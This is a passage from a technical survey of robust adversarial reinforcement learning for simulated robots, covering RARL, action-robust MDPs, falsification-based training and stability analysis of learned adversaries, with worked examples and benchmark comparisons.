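Pinto and colleagues chose to give the adversary powers that the protagonist lacks, rather than the protagonist's own controls. They liken sharing controls to a driving student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. A designer who knows a robot's weak points can aim the adversary's forces there. In a simulator, the adversary could also change the friction or the mass in mid-stride, though the experiments used only forces. The Hopper adversary's forces still had an effect similar to lowering the friction. While the robot was in the air, the adversary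 pushed horizontally against its motion. When the foot touched the ground, the adversary pushed against gravity, which lightens the contact and so reduces the grip.

### The force limit is not a percentile

Pinto and colleagues present RARL as a way to optimise CVaR, the average return over the worst cases, without sampling many simulators as EPOpt does. They argue that an adversary that minimises return produces bad trajectories directly, and that raising its force limit corresponds to training on a lower percentile of returns.

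This is only an analogy, because the adversary implicit in CVaR can only change how often existing trajectories occur, whereas a push on the foot generally creates a trajectory that would never have occurred without it. Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *ACReL*, call RARL's CVaR objective informal because a range of forces does not correspond to any particular ε.

They also give an exact version, in which the adversary multiplies the probability of each possible next state by a factor of its choice, and the product of these factors along a trajectory may not exceed a budget η. At the equilibrium of this game, the protagonist's policy is optimal for CVaR at ε = 1/η, provided that both networks can represent the optimal strategies. For example, a budget of 25 corresponds to the worst 4 per cent, and lets the adversary double the probability of a bad step four times (2⁴ = 16) but not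 five (2⁵ = 32).

A limit that applies separately to each step has no such meaning. An adversary free to double the odds at each of 1,000 steps could make almost any possible disaster likely. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws the same distinction between a budget for the whole trajectory and a limit per step. RARL's force limit applies per step. The exact version, however, needs a simulator with random transitions whose probabilities the trainer can read and alter, whereas a physics engine normally computes a single next state.

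A designer cannot set RARL to target the worst 10 per cent of cases and has to find a workable limit on the adversary's force by trial. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), attacks that are too strong make the task unsolvable and leave nothing to learn from, while attacks that are too weak produce little robustness. Workable limits differ enormously between tasks. Reddi and colleagues set the limit at 0.0005 for Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, at 1 for Hopper and at 10 for a running four-legged robot. On sensitive tasks like Acrobot, larger forces made the protagonist's policy collapse completely.

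Sparse rewards make the choice harder still, because the adversary can keep the protagonist from ever finding the reward. In *UACER*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained RARL five times on a sparse-reward cart-pole task and then tested each policy against a new adversary. The average return was 107 with a spread of 183, so some runs must have learned the task while others failed.

### Results on five simulated robots

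Pinto and colleagues compared RARL with plain TRPO on five MuJoCo tasks, training 50 policies per task from different random seeds. Each player's network had two hidden layers of 64 units. Training lasted 100 iterations on the pendulum and 500 on the other tasks. The table shows the returns and standard deviations for each method's best policy with no adversary present.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | TRPO | RARL |
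|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Centre of the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Walker2d | Both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3614 ± 2 | 3590 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 ± 2 | 354 ± 2 |

RARL's best policy from 50 runs is 7 per cent better than the best from ordinary training on HalfCheetah and 8 per cent better on Walker2d, but about 1 per cent worse on Hopper and Swimmer. The best run is a poor guide to a typical one, however, and the average over all 50 was higher with RARL on all four of the harder tasks. On Hopper, the runs also varied much less. The adversary seems to have made poor runs rarer on Hopper and Swimmer without raising the best result. This is useful because only a small fraction of ordinary training runs on a task like Walker2d produce a stable walk.

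Pinto and colleagues then ran a harder test, in which they froze each finished protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. This measures the worst case better than reusing the adversary from training. RARL's policies did better than TRPO's, but the test favored them because they had trained against similar forces and the TRPO policies had trained against none.

The tests with changed physics are more informative, because neither method had trained on them. These tests raised and lowered the torso mass from its training value, which was 6.36 for HalfCheetah and 3.53 for Hopper and Walker2d. RARL's returns were more robust than TRPO's to these changes and to changes in friction, which sharply reduced TRPO's returns. Further tests on Hopper and HalfCheetah varied mass and friction together, and RARL had higher returns for most combinations. The Hopper and Walker2d results are more impressive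 than HalfCheetah's, because the adversary had never applied force to the torso in those two environments.

Pinto and colleagues compared their method only with a policy trained in one undisturbed simulator, which is easy to beat on robustness. They cited Rajeswaran and colleagues, who had already tested EPOpt on Hopper with varied mass and friction, but did not compare the two methods. They also did not train a policy against random forces, so their results cannot show whether the adversary needed to learn.

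### Would random pushes have done as well?

In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) ran the missing comparisons on two pendulum tasks, with 20 seeds per method. They trained every method with DDPG, then removed the adversary and measured the accumulated cost (lower is better) under a constant sideways force or with changed masses.

On a double pendulum, training with random pushes did better than training with RARL's learned ones for test forces up to 2, and in eight of the nine combinations of masses. RARL did better at forces of 4 and 6. On a single pendulum under the largest force, RARL's cost was 28.5, compared with 28.8 for training with no disturbance and 41.0 for training with random pushes. In the worst combination of masses, the cost was 21.9 for RARL, 39.2 for random pushes and 11.8 for domain randomisation over a range that included the test masses.

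These results are inconclusive. RARL's cost of 28.5 has a standard deviation of 19 across seeds, so its tie with undisturbed training is very rough. The random pushes were also not matched in size to the learned ones. They followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 3, so on the single pendulum about 40 per cent of them exceeded the adversary's limit of 2.5.

Lee and Lee's method, CoDRA, shows that training against a learned adversary can work better than training with random pushes if something restrains the adversary. Their adversary maximises the ratio of accumulated cost to accumulated squared force. Doubling every push quadruples the denominator, so it raises the ratio only if the cost more than quadruples. Morimoto and Doya had also penalised their disturber for the size of its disturbance, but with a weight that someone had to choose. On the double pendulum at a test force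 of 2, CoDRA's cost was 0.62, against 2.54 for random pushes. On the single pendulum, CoDRA also did better than random pushes under the largest force (34.1 against 41.0) and in the worst combination of masses (16.7 against 39.2), but slightly worse with no disturbance (1.91 against 1.45). RARL's unrestrained adversary did better still under the largest force.

Reddi and colleagues retested RARL more widely, on 15 MuJoCo problems with ten seeds each. Both players used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience and rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied. Compared with SAC trained alone, RARL was 10.1 per cent better when conditions such as mass and friction changed, but its performance score was 5.7 per cent lower. They attribute the lower score to the strong forces they had deliberately chosen, which they say got in the way of learning. The improvement in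 ordinary performance that Pinto and colleagues had reported did not carry over to these tasks.

### The cost of the adversary's turn

Simulation in an adversary phase does not directly improve the protagonist, so comparisons at equal numbers of iterations are misleading. Pinto and colleagues gave RARL and TRPO the same number of iterations, so if each iteration contained one update per player, RARL used 1,000 batches on the harder tasks and TRPO used 500. They did not report TRPO's results with twice the data.

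Common implementations of algorithms that reuse stored experience also have this waste. Reddi and colleagues ran 200 iterations, each with 5 episodes per player and 500 steps per episode. This gave the protagonist and the adversary 500,000 steps each, stored in separate buffers. Wu and colleagues still used the same alternation and separation in 2025. In Lee and Lee's method, every stored step can train both players because the critic takes both players' actions as input.

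A trainer can also give the adversary fewer updates. With ten protagonist updates for each adversary update, training the adversary takes only 9 per cent of the simulation, but the adversary has less opportunity to adapt to the new protagonist.

### Searching for broken rules

In *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020) still trained on hard cases but replaced the adversary network with a search for violations of a rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order and timing of events. Some traffic rules are much easier to state this way than as a reward. For example, the ban on overtaking on the right except in congested traffic depends on a sequence of events.

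In their experiments, the protagonist controls a car that follows another on a motorway, and the rule is that it must never collide or drive backwards. Every simulated drive gets a number that is positive if the car obeyed the rule and negative if it broke it, and whose size is the margin. For the ban on collisions, this is essentially the smallest gap between the cars during the drive. The search then works by the cross-entropy method:

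1. Draw many starting conditions and acceleration patterns for the leading car from a probability distribution.
2. Simulate the current protagonist in each and sort the drives by their margin.
3. Keep the few with the smallest margins, fit the distribution to them, and repeat.

Every ten training iterations, the search supplies ten new scenarios for the protagonist to practise on. To keep the task solvable, the leading car always starts far enough ahead for the follower to stop in time, assuming equal brakes and a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, this distance is 9 metres. This rule serves the same purpose as RARL's force limit, but the distance can be calculated from the physics of braking, without trial and error.

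Wang and colleagues trained ten policies per method and tested each on 28,037 scenarios built from recorded German motorway traffic. With a braking assistant, plain PPO collided in 4.59 per cent of scenarios, RARL in 2.70 per cent and the falsification method in 0.015 per cent, or about four collisions per policy. With adaptive cruise control, the rates were 0.24 per cent, 0.17 per cent and zero.

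They explain the difference by saying that a learned adversary looks for low reward, which is not always dangerous. This may explain the cruise control result, where the reward also falls when the car lags behind. It cannot explain the braking result, where the reward is −1 for a collision or for reversing and 0 otherwise, so only a violation lowers it. A more likely reason is that the learned adversary gets no signal until a crash, whereas the search can measure the gap as it shrinks. The search also chose where the leading car started, which the learned adversary could not do, and the learned adversary was updated only once for every ten updates of the protagonist. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the temporal logic. It also leaves out some of the computation, since the algorithm's step count excludes the search's simulations.

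Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, applied the approach to the collision regulations for ships. A rule such as "give way if the courses cross" holds trivially when the ships never meet, so they first search for scenarios that lead to an encounter and then for ones in which the trained ship breaks the rule. The other ship has to obey the rules, so the violation is the trained ship's fault.

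On 10,000 random scenarios, compliance in actual encounters rose from 78 per cent with ordinary training to about 90 per cent. On scenarios the search generated, it rose from 36 to about 72 per cent. But the ships reached their destination in only about 45 per cent of the random scenarios, compared with 75 per cent with ordinary training. Müller and colleagues tuned the training settings for the ordinary method and reused them for the others, which may account for part of this loss.

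## Action-robust policies, from 2019

Simulator ensembles require a designer to choose ranges for physical constants, and learned pushes require points of attack and a force limit. Tessler and colleagues replaced these settings with a single number, α, by making the adversary act through the protagonist's own controls. Pinto and colleagues had deliberately avoided shared controls, but sharing them makes the game much easier to analyse. In one of the game's two versions, the inner problem reduces to finding the action with the lowest value in each state.

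Actions also go wrong in practice, however accurate the simulator is. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a robot with noisy or failing actuators and a patient who refuses a recommended drug, forgets it or takes too much.

### Two ways to share the controls

At each step, the protagonist chooses an action a and the adversary chooses an action b from the same set. In a probabilistic action-robust MDP (PR-MDP), the environment executes a with probability 1 − α and b with probability α. In a noisy action-robust MDP (NR-MDP), it executes the weighted average (1 − α)a + αb.

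Suppose a motor accepts torques from −1 to 1, the protagonist chooses 0.8, the adversary chooses −1, and α is 0.1. In the PR-MDP, the motor applies 0.8 90% of the time and −1 the other 10%. In the NR-MDP, it applies 0.62 every time. Tessler and colleagues compare the PR-MDP to occasional sudden shoves and the NR-MDP to a constant interfering force, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than its model. The NR-MDP needs actions that can be averaged, whereas the PR-MDP also works with discrete choices such as left or right.

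### An uncertainty set from one number

The PR-MDP is a robust MDP in disguise. If the protagonist chooses a in state s, the next state follows the distribution

(1 − α) P(· | s, a) + α P(· | s, b),

and the reward is the same mixture of r(s, a) and r(s, b). Letting b run over all actions, and all random mixtures of actions, produces a set of possible models around the original one. Tessler and colleagues show that this set is convex and rectangular, so the theory of robust dynamic programming applies to it. Nobody has to estimate the set from data, because α and the original MDP determine it completely.

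They acknowledge a drawback to this convenience, which is that the set contains only disturbances that some available action could cause. For example, no value of α covers a gust of wind that moves a robot in a way that none of its motors could.

The value function follows in two lines. Write Q(s, a) for the value of executing a in s and continuing from there:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

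When the players choose a and b, the step is worth (1 − α)Q(s, a) + αQ(s, b). The adversary's choice does not appear in the first term and the protagonist's does not appear in the second, so each player can optimise its own term and ignore the other:

V(s) = (1 − α) max over a of Q(s, a) + α min over b of Q(s, b).

At α = 0, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. For any α, the order in which the players commit makes no difference, and each player has an optimal deterministic policy. They don't need to randomize as they would in matching pennies, because the adversary cannot change the protagonist's action when that action is executed.

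### Staying away from the drop

A small example shows how this equation changes behaviour. A robot can stand in one of two places, N or F. N gives a reward of 1 per step but is next to a drop, and a robot that goes over the drop gets no reward from then on. F gives a reward of 0.8 per step and has no drop beside it. From either place the robot can stay or move to the other without penalty, and at N it can also step over the edge. The discount factor is 0.9.

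With α = 0, the best policy is to stay at N, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, compared with 8 for staying at F.

Now let α = 0.1. If the protagonist insists on staying at N, the adversary steps over the edge whenever it gets control, and the value of N falls to 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.26. Suppose instead that the protagonist always heads for F. The adversary's worst action at N is still the drop, and at F it is to move the robot to N. The values then satisfy

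V(N) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 V(F) + 0.1 × 0),
V(F) = 0.8 + 0.9 × (0.9 V(F) + 0.1 V(N)),

which gives V(F) = 7.60 and V(N) = 7.16. F is now worth more than N, so heading for F is the protagonist's best choice in both places and the solution is consistent. The robot at F is not perfectly safe, but the adversary needs control on two successive steps to destroy it, which has a probability of 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10.

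The preferred place changes at α = 1/36, so a slip rate of just under 3 per cent is enough to make the lower-reward place better. If no slips occur, the robust policy gets a return of 8 instead of 10, a fifth less.

### Preparing for attacks that never occur in training

Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues independently arrived at the same equation as a learning rule in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (2019). They modified Q-learning, which keeps a table of Q values and after each step moves one entry towards the reward plus γ times the highest value in the next state. Their version replaces that highest value with (1 − α) times the highest plus α times the lowest. They write κ for α and note that an earlier method by Gaskett is comparable. With this rule, the learner can prepare for attacks without experiencing any, if their frequency is known or can be guessed.

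The convergence proof uses the fact that if no entry in the table changes by more than some amount, then the maximum, the minimum and a weighted average of the two also change by no more than that amount. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single robust solution, as they do in ordinary dynamic programming.

Klima and colleagues tested the rule in a grid world with puddles. The robot lost 1 point for each move and 100 for stepping into a puddle, which also sent it back to the start. They trained for 100,000 episodes without attacks, then tested with attack probabilities of 0.001 to 0.2 per state. The robust version of Q-learning did better than the standard algorithms across this range. Even at 0.001, it found a route as short as the one from ordinary Q-learning but further from the puddles. With α fixed at 0.1 in training, it still beat the standard methods at most of the other attack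 rates they tried, so the rule could help even when α was a wrong guess at the attack rate.

In a second grid world, where the robot walks along a cliff, the robust rule lost most of its advantage and did about as well as SARSA and Expected SARSA. These two standard algorithms estimate the value of the policy they are following, including its random exploratory moves. Klima and colleagues attribute the result to the small number of safe routes along the cliff. Exploration probably contributes as well, since making a random move in a tenth of steps already makes it risky to walk near the edge.

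### When the best policy has to randomise

The NR-MDP has no such tidy equation, because both choices enter the same term:

V(s) = max over π min over b of E( Q(s, (1 − α)a + αb) ),

where π is a probability distribution over the protagonist's actions a. Tessler and colleagues prove with a one-state problem that this distribution can matter. Actions lie between −1 and 1, and the reward is the square of the executed action. Take α = 1/2, so that the executed action is (a + b)/2. Whatever fixed action a the protagonist chooses, the adversary answers with b = −a, and the reward is 0. If the protagonist instead picks 1 or −1 by a fair coin toss, the expected reward is

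½ × ((1 + b)/2)² + ½ × ((−1 + b)/2)² = (1 + b²)/4,

which is at least 0.25 for every b. The adversary does best with b = 0.

The difference remains when the adversary is weaker. For α up to 1/2, the best fixed action guarantees (1 − 2α)² and the coin toss guarantees (1 − α)². At α = 0.1 these are 0.64 and 0.81. In the PR-MDP version of the problem, the fixed action 1 is already optimal. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the protagonist has control, which guarantees an average of 0.5 at α = 1/2.

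Randomness helps in the NR-MDP because the squared reward has peaks at both ends of the range, and the adversary has to guard against both. If Q is concave in the action, it has a single peak, and the minimax theorem implies that a fixed action is enough. However, a walking robot's value function is not guaranteed to be concave.

### Policy iteration with an adversary

Tessler and colleagues solve the PR-MDP by probabilistic robust policy iteration, which repeats two steps from any initial adversary:

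1. Hold the adversary fixed and find the protagonist's best policy against it. This is an ordinary MDP, and any solver will do.
2. Compute Q for the two current policies together, and let the adversary switch to the action with the lowest Q in each state.

The two players do unequal amounts of work. The protagonist solves a whole MDP, while the adversary looks only one step ahead. The roles can also be swapped without losing the guarantee. The example with the drop takes three rounds at α = 0.1, starting from a harmless adversary that never moves the robot:

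| Round | Adversary's action at N | Adversary's action at F | Protagonist heads for | V(N) | V(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay | Stay | N | 10 | 9.78 |
| 2 | Step over the edge | Stay | F | 7.48 | 8 |
| 3 | Step over the edge | Move to N | F | 7.16 | 7.60 |

In round 2 the adversary does not yet exploit the weakness of F, because in round 1 N was still the better place for the robot. A move to N becomes harmful only after the protagonist has changed its policy. The proof shows that the values always approach the solution from above, because each is the best return against one particular adversary, which may not be the worst one.

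A softer version changes the adversary gradually. It uses the Frank-Wolfe method, which minimises a function over a convex set by finding the point in the set that minimises the function's linear approximation and then moving part of the way there. Here the set contains every way of assigning action probabilities to states. An ordinary gradient step could leave this set by making a probability negative, but a mixture of two policies is always a policy. The linear approximation weights each action's probability by its Q value, so the policy that minimises it puts all the probability on the action with the lowest Q in each state. That is the same adversary as in step 2 above. The update is therefore

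new adversary = (1 − η) × old adversary + η × greedy adversary,

with a step size η between 0 and 1, and η = 1 gives back the original algorithm.

Each round multiplies the largest error in the value function by at most 1 − η + γη. The proof splits the error in the same proportions as the update. The part from the old adversary may not shrink at all, while the part from the greedy one is multiplied by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.9 at η = 1 and 0.99 at η = 0.1, so cutting the error to a hundredth takes at most 44 rounds at η = 1 and 459 at η = 0.1. A smaller η slows progress, but the more gradual updates should suffer less from errors in Q. This is known for the single-player version, but Tessler and colleagues left it unproved for two players because a small change in the adversary can cause a large change in the protagonist's best reply.

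Liu and colleagues point out that solving an MDP in every round requires knowing the rewards and transition probabilities, which is an obstacle in practice. Their algorithm, ARRLC, learns from interaction instead.

### Why the noisy version is harder

In a general two-player game, the adversary's one-step update chooses the action b that minimises the value left after the protagonist's best reply. In the PR-MDP, that reply is the same for every b, so the update reduces to minimising Q(s, b). In the NR-MDP, the best reply depends on b, so the update is a small min-max problem in every state, and its solution may be randomised.

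The squared-reward problem shows what goes wrong when the adversary doesn't anticipate the protagonist's reply. Let α be 1/2 again, and let the adversary start at b = −1. The protagonist's best reply is a = −1, so the executed action is −1 and the reward is 1. The greedy adversary then switches to b = 1, the protagonist switches to a = 1, and the reward is 1 again. This cycle repeats forever, and the algorithm reports a value of 1 in every round although the true value is 0.25. Small steps don't fix this, because the adversary then in effect picks −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the protagonist still gets about 0.5. An adversary that anticipates the reply chooses b = 0 immediately and limits the protagonist to 0.25.

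Policy iteration with the full min-max update converges for the NR-MDP too, with the factor γ. When Tessler and colleagues moved to neural networks, they still used the simpler greedy scheme for both problems, and they call it a heuristic for the NR-MDP.

### Action-robust DDPG

Their practical algorithm extends DDPG. One network, μ(s; θ), outputs the protagonist's action and another, ν(s; ω), outputs the adversary's. A single critic estimates Q for the action that the environment executes. The gradients are

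∇_θ J = (1 − α) E( ∇_θ μ(s; θ) ∇_a Q(s, a) ),
∇_ω J = α E( ∇_ω ν(s; ω) ∇_a Q(s, a) ),

and training moves θ up its gradient and ω down its own. For the PR-MDP, each player measures the slope of Q at its own action. For the NR-MDP, both measure it at the blended action. The players in the PR-MDP thus ignore each other within a step and interact only through the critic, which learns to predict

r + γ( (1 − α) Q(s′, μ(s′; θ)) + α Q(s′, ν(s′; ω)) ).

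For the NR-MDP, the critic's target contains the single term Q(s′, (1 − α)μ(s′; θ) + αν(s′; ω)).

This design removes much of the waste in RARL's alternating phases. The stored transitions record the executed action, and the simulator responds to that action the same way whichever player chose it. Both players can therefore train from one buffer, and old data stay valid when the adversary changes. Training the adversary takes extra gradient updates but no separate simulation.

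Tessler and colleagues tuned the algorithm on Hopper. They varied α from 0.01 to 0.2, the number of protagonist updates per adversary update, and the type of exploration noise. They trained each configuration with five random seeds, then tested the final policies for 100 episodes without an adversary and with body masses not used in training. The PR-MDP version worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15 and got worse on either side. The NR-MDP version was often competitive, but its results showed no clear pattern, and slight changes in the settings could change them drastically.

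Tessler et al. had expected the NR-MDP to correspond to errors in mass, but the PR-MDP was more dependable in a test of such errors. One possible explanation from the theory is that both networks are deterministic, which loses nothing in the PR-MDP but may exclude the best policy in the NR-MDP.

The remaining tests used an α of 0.1 for both versions, with ten protagonist updates per adversary update for the PR-MDP and one for the NR-MDP. On most of the other MuJoCo tasks, both versions beat DDPG when masses changed and when random actions sometimes replaced the chosen ones. They also tended to do better with no disturbance at all. Robustness cannot explain that last result, because an optimal policy for the undisturbed problem has the highest undisturbed return by definition. DDPG had evidently not found such a policy, and training with the adversary helped the search. The adversary can help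 by adding exploration, since the PR-MDP version beat the baseline on Hopper even without added exploration noise.

The exception was InvertedPendulum, where the PR-MDP version did worse than ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit the task, or that an adversary with full control in a tenth of the steps is too strong for any policy to keep the pole balanced. So α still needs tuning even though it is a single number, much like RARL's force limit.

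### Which part of the training helps

Tessler and colleagues ran two further tests on the same algorithm to examine where the improvement comes from. In one, they let the protagonist act alone while collecting data and used the adversary only in the gradient and critic updates. This would be attractive on a real machine, where an adversary's actions could cause damage. The NR-MDP version kept nearly all of its improvement, but to their surprise, the PR-MDP version lost its improvement.

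A likely reason is that the PR-MDP critic has to estimate the value of the adversary's action itself, which may be at the opposite end of the range from the protagonist's. If that action is never executed, the critic has no data on it. In the NR-MDP with α = 0.1, the blended action is always close to the protagonist's own, so ordinary exploration covers it.

In the other test, Tessler and colleagues reversed the ratio and gave the adversary several updates for each update of the protagonist. This made performance worse, although in theory it should make no difference to the PR-MDP, whose solution does not depend on which player commits first. The comparison used the same number of training steps, so the protagonist received fewer updates, and that alone may explain the drop. They also think a faster adversary may drive training to a poor solution.

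*Neetyabhas* (2026) applies the NR-MDP outside robotics, to simulated public policy, where the adversary's small share of the action represents people who act against the policymaker's directive. It replaces DDPG with TD3 and notes that no theoretical bounds hold once neural networks represent the policies and values.

### Searching the critic instead of training an adversary

An adversary network lags behind the protagonist and takes time to train. Since the critic already estimates the value of any action, a trainer can search it directly for the worst perturbation. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, do this for perturbations δ that the adversary adds to the action, with no component larger than a limit ε. Their pessimistic critic Q_adv satisfies

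Q_adv(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E( min over |δ| ≤ ε of E( Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) ) ),

where a′ is the policy's next action. For a fixed policy, repeated substitution converges at rate γ to the value under the worst possible adversary, so the inner problem needs no second player. The limit is comparable in size to that of the NR-MDP. An NR-MDP adversary with α = 0.1 can shift an action between −1 and 1 by at most 0.2, and Nie and colleagues used values of ε from 0.1 to 0.3.

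Improving the policy still means solving a max-min problem, which the algorithm does approximately. At each update, it takes 15 to 20 small gradient steps on the critic to search for the worst δ, then adjusts the policy to increase a weighted sum of the ordinary and pessimistic values, with weights between 0.4 and 0.6. This balances average and worst-case performance. In the version based on TD3, the gradients of the two values sometimes conflict, so the algorithm removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other. Without this correction, the return on Hopper under one of the attacks fell from 2554 to 1025.

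In a simple maze, TD3 learned a path close to the walls, while the robust version kept a safe distance from them, like the robot near the drop.

In the main tests, Nie and colleagues attacked each finished policy in several ways. In the strongest attack, they trained a new pessimistic critic against that policy and chose the worst perturbation at every step. The table gives the average return without an attack, followed by the return under the strongest one.

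| Task | TD3 | TD3 trained with random noise | PR-MDP or NR-MDP | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5548 / 719 | 5330 / 2130 | 705 / 56 | 6228 / 2853 |
| Walker2d | 3953 / 740 | 3830 / 1064 | 2616 / 1070 | 4725 / 1172 |
| Hopper | 3155 / 621 | 2887 / 778 | 2865 / 806 | 3618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9745 / 2941 | 11167 / 2902 | 1461 / 676 | 12088 / 3228 |

The new method scored highest in every row, but under the strongest attack its lead over the next best method exceeded the reported errors only on Ant. Its lead was clearer under a milder attack that uses an ordinary critic to choose the perturbations. On Walker2d, for instance, it scored 4006 under that attack, compared with 1938 for TD3 and 3189 for training with random noise. It also coped with larger perturbations than it had trained on. When trained with ε = 0.2 and tested with random perturbations of size 0.4, it scored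 4079 on Walker2d, compared with 1508 for TD3.

The poor results of the older action-robust methods contradict the earlier finding that they usually improve performance. On Ant and HalfCheetah they did far worse than plain TD3 even without an attack. Nie and colleagues reported the better of the two older versions in each case, which favours the baseline. But they ran the older methods with the settings recommended in the original work, which had been chosen on Hopper, while tuning ε and the weights of their own method for each task. On Hopper, the gap between the older methods and the new one is much smaller. Under the milder attack, the better of the older methods scored 2381, against 2554 for the new method and 1110 for TD3. The table is therefore stronger evidence that the older settings transfer badly to other tasks than that the older idea fails.

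The search uses extra computation rather than extra simulation. For the same number of training steps on Walker2d, the new method took 5.41 hours and TD3 took 1.87. The new method matched TD3's undisturbed performance after about half the steps, which took 2.70 hours. The version based on PPO took 3.05 hours, compared with 1.60 for PPO, and matched PPO's performance after 1.48 hours. Most of the extra time goes to the gradient steps used to find δ.

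### Checking only the corners

*Accelerating Action-Robust Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient via Parallel Optimization* (Kim and Shibuya, 2026), a short conference paper, removes even this search from the NR-MDP. If every motor accepts commands between −B and B, the adversary's possible actions form a box. The adversary chooses only among the box's corners, where every motor runs at full power in one direction or the other. Hopper has three motors, so its box has eight corners. The critic evaluates all of them in parallel, and the algorithm picks the one with the lowest value.

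Kim and Shibuya justify this with an approximation for small α, where the adversary can shift the executed action only slightly. If the current action lies at the edge of the permitted range, Q is roughly linear in the shift, and a linear function has its minimum at a corner. If the action lies inside the range, the slope is zero at the optimum, so the location of the minimum depends on the curvature. The argument then needs Q to be concave, which is plausible because the protagonist has chosen its action to be near a peak of Q. Kim and Shibuya instead describe the function as convex, but a convex function can have its minimum in the middle of the box. The minimum can indeed fall there, as in the problem with squared rewards, where the adversary's best action was 0, the middle of its range.

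On Hopper with α = 0.1, they measured the training time per 1,000 steps:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Action-robust DDPG, ten protagonist updates per adversary update | 3.67 |
| Action-robust DDPG, equal numbers of updates | 6.54 |
| Corner search | 3.69 |

The corner search was about 44 per cent faster than training with equal numbers of updates, and nearly as robust when the body mass varied from 0.1 to 2.1 times its normal value. Updating the adversary less often saves just as much time, but Kim and Shibuya say it typically reduces robustness. They tested only one task, which has few motors. The number of corners doubles with every motor, so Ant, with eight motors, has 256 corners, and a humanoid with 17 has 131,072. They cite an earlier NR-MDP solver that samples its policies by Langevin dynamics, but they did not test against it.

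### Starting from recorded data

All of these methods assume that the protagonist can interact freely with its environment during training. In offline reinforcement learning it trains on a fixed set of recorded experience, which is safer on real machines but conflicts with action robustness. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, attribute the conflict to the way offline methods keep the policy close to the recorded actions, a standard precaution because the critic's estimates for other actions are unreliable. Compensating for a disturbance often requires unusual actions. For example, if a worn motor delivers only 70 per cent of the commanded torque, the policy has to command about 1.4 times as much, and records from a healthy robot may contain no such commands.

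Their remedy is to train on the recorded data first, then drop the precaution and continue in a simulator with disturbed actions. Before this second stage, a search finds perturbations that harm the pre-trained policy. Each perturbation scales the joint commands by fixed proportions, and the second stage applies them with some probability q. The computationally heavy inner search runs only once, in advance, but the method again has the weakness of a fixed adversary.

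On simulated legged robots, the combined method was more robust than offline training alone and learned faster than training from scratch. It was most robust when tested with the same kind of perturbation used in the second stage. Ayabe and colleagues also tried raising q during training. Raising it steadily reduced performance in undisturbed conditions, but adjusting it according to the policy's recent returns avoided much of that loss.

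## Unstable updates, overfitting to one adversary, and the repairs, from 2020

Early users of learned adversaries set force limits and update ratios by trial and error, with little idea why training sometimes collapsed. Two studies helped to explain it. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) showed that alternating updates to the policy and the adversary can destabilise even a linear system, the easiest case in control theory. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) showed that a policy trained against one adversary may do badly against another. Most of the later methods described here try to fix one of these two problems.

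### A game with a known solution

Zhang and colleagues chose a game that theory can solve exactly. The next state is a linear function of the current state x, the protagonist's control u and the adversary's disturbance w:

x′ = Ax + Bu + Cw.

The cost at each step is Qx² + Rᵤu² − R_w w². The protagonist minimises the total cost and the adversary maximises it. The first two terms penalise the protagonist for distance from zero and for its own effort, and the last penalises the adversary for the size of its push, as in H-infinity control. With several state variables the coefficients become matrices, but one dimension is enough to show what goes wrong.

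Under standard assumptions, this game has a pure Nash equilibrium in which both players respond in proportion to the state, with u = −Kx and w = −Lx, so training only has to find K and L. The total cost is not convex in K or concave in L, but every point where both gradients are zero is an equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues also used exact gradients in their examples, which removes sampling noise. If training still fails, the cause is the starting point or how the players take turns updating.

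### The price of a push

The total cost can be infinite even if the protagonist controls the undisturbed system well. Suppose that, with the protagonist's control included, the system is x′ = 0.5x + w, and the adversary maximizes the total cost Σ(x² − c²w²), where c sets the penalty on the disturbance w. If the adversary chooses w = 1 at every step, x approaches 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and each further step adds about 4 − c² to the total. This is positive for c below 2, so the total grows without bound as the adversary continues.

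The factor of 2 is this system's worst-case gain, because no other pattern of pushes produces a larger state relative to its size. The inner problem has a stable solution only if c exceeds 2. At c = 3, starting from x = 1, the adversary's best choice is a small push, w ≈ 0.094x, which raises the total from 1.33 to 1.42.

A different controller might give the system x′ = 0.8x + w. This system is also stable on its own, but its gain is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so at c = 3 the adversary's payoff has no limit. The protagonist therefore needs to start with more than a controller that works without disturbances.

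Zhang and colleagues therefore require the starting K to meet a robust stability condition. K must stabilise the undisturbed system, and the worst-case gain from disturbance to cost, in units set by the price R_w, must be below 1. In one dimension this gain is

|C| · √(Q + RᵤK²) / ( √R_w · (1 − |A − BK|) ).

For the system above, with no penalty on control, it reduces to 2/c. Their formal definition uses a Riccati equation, whose solution is the worst-case cost of K, but they show that the two versions are equivalent.

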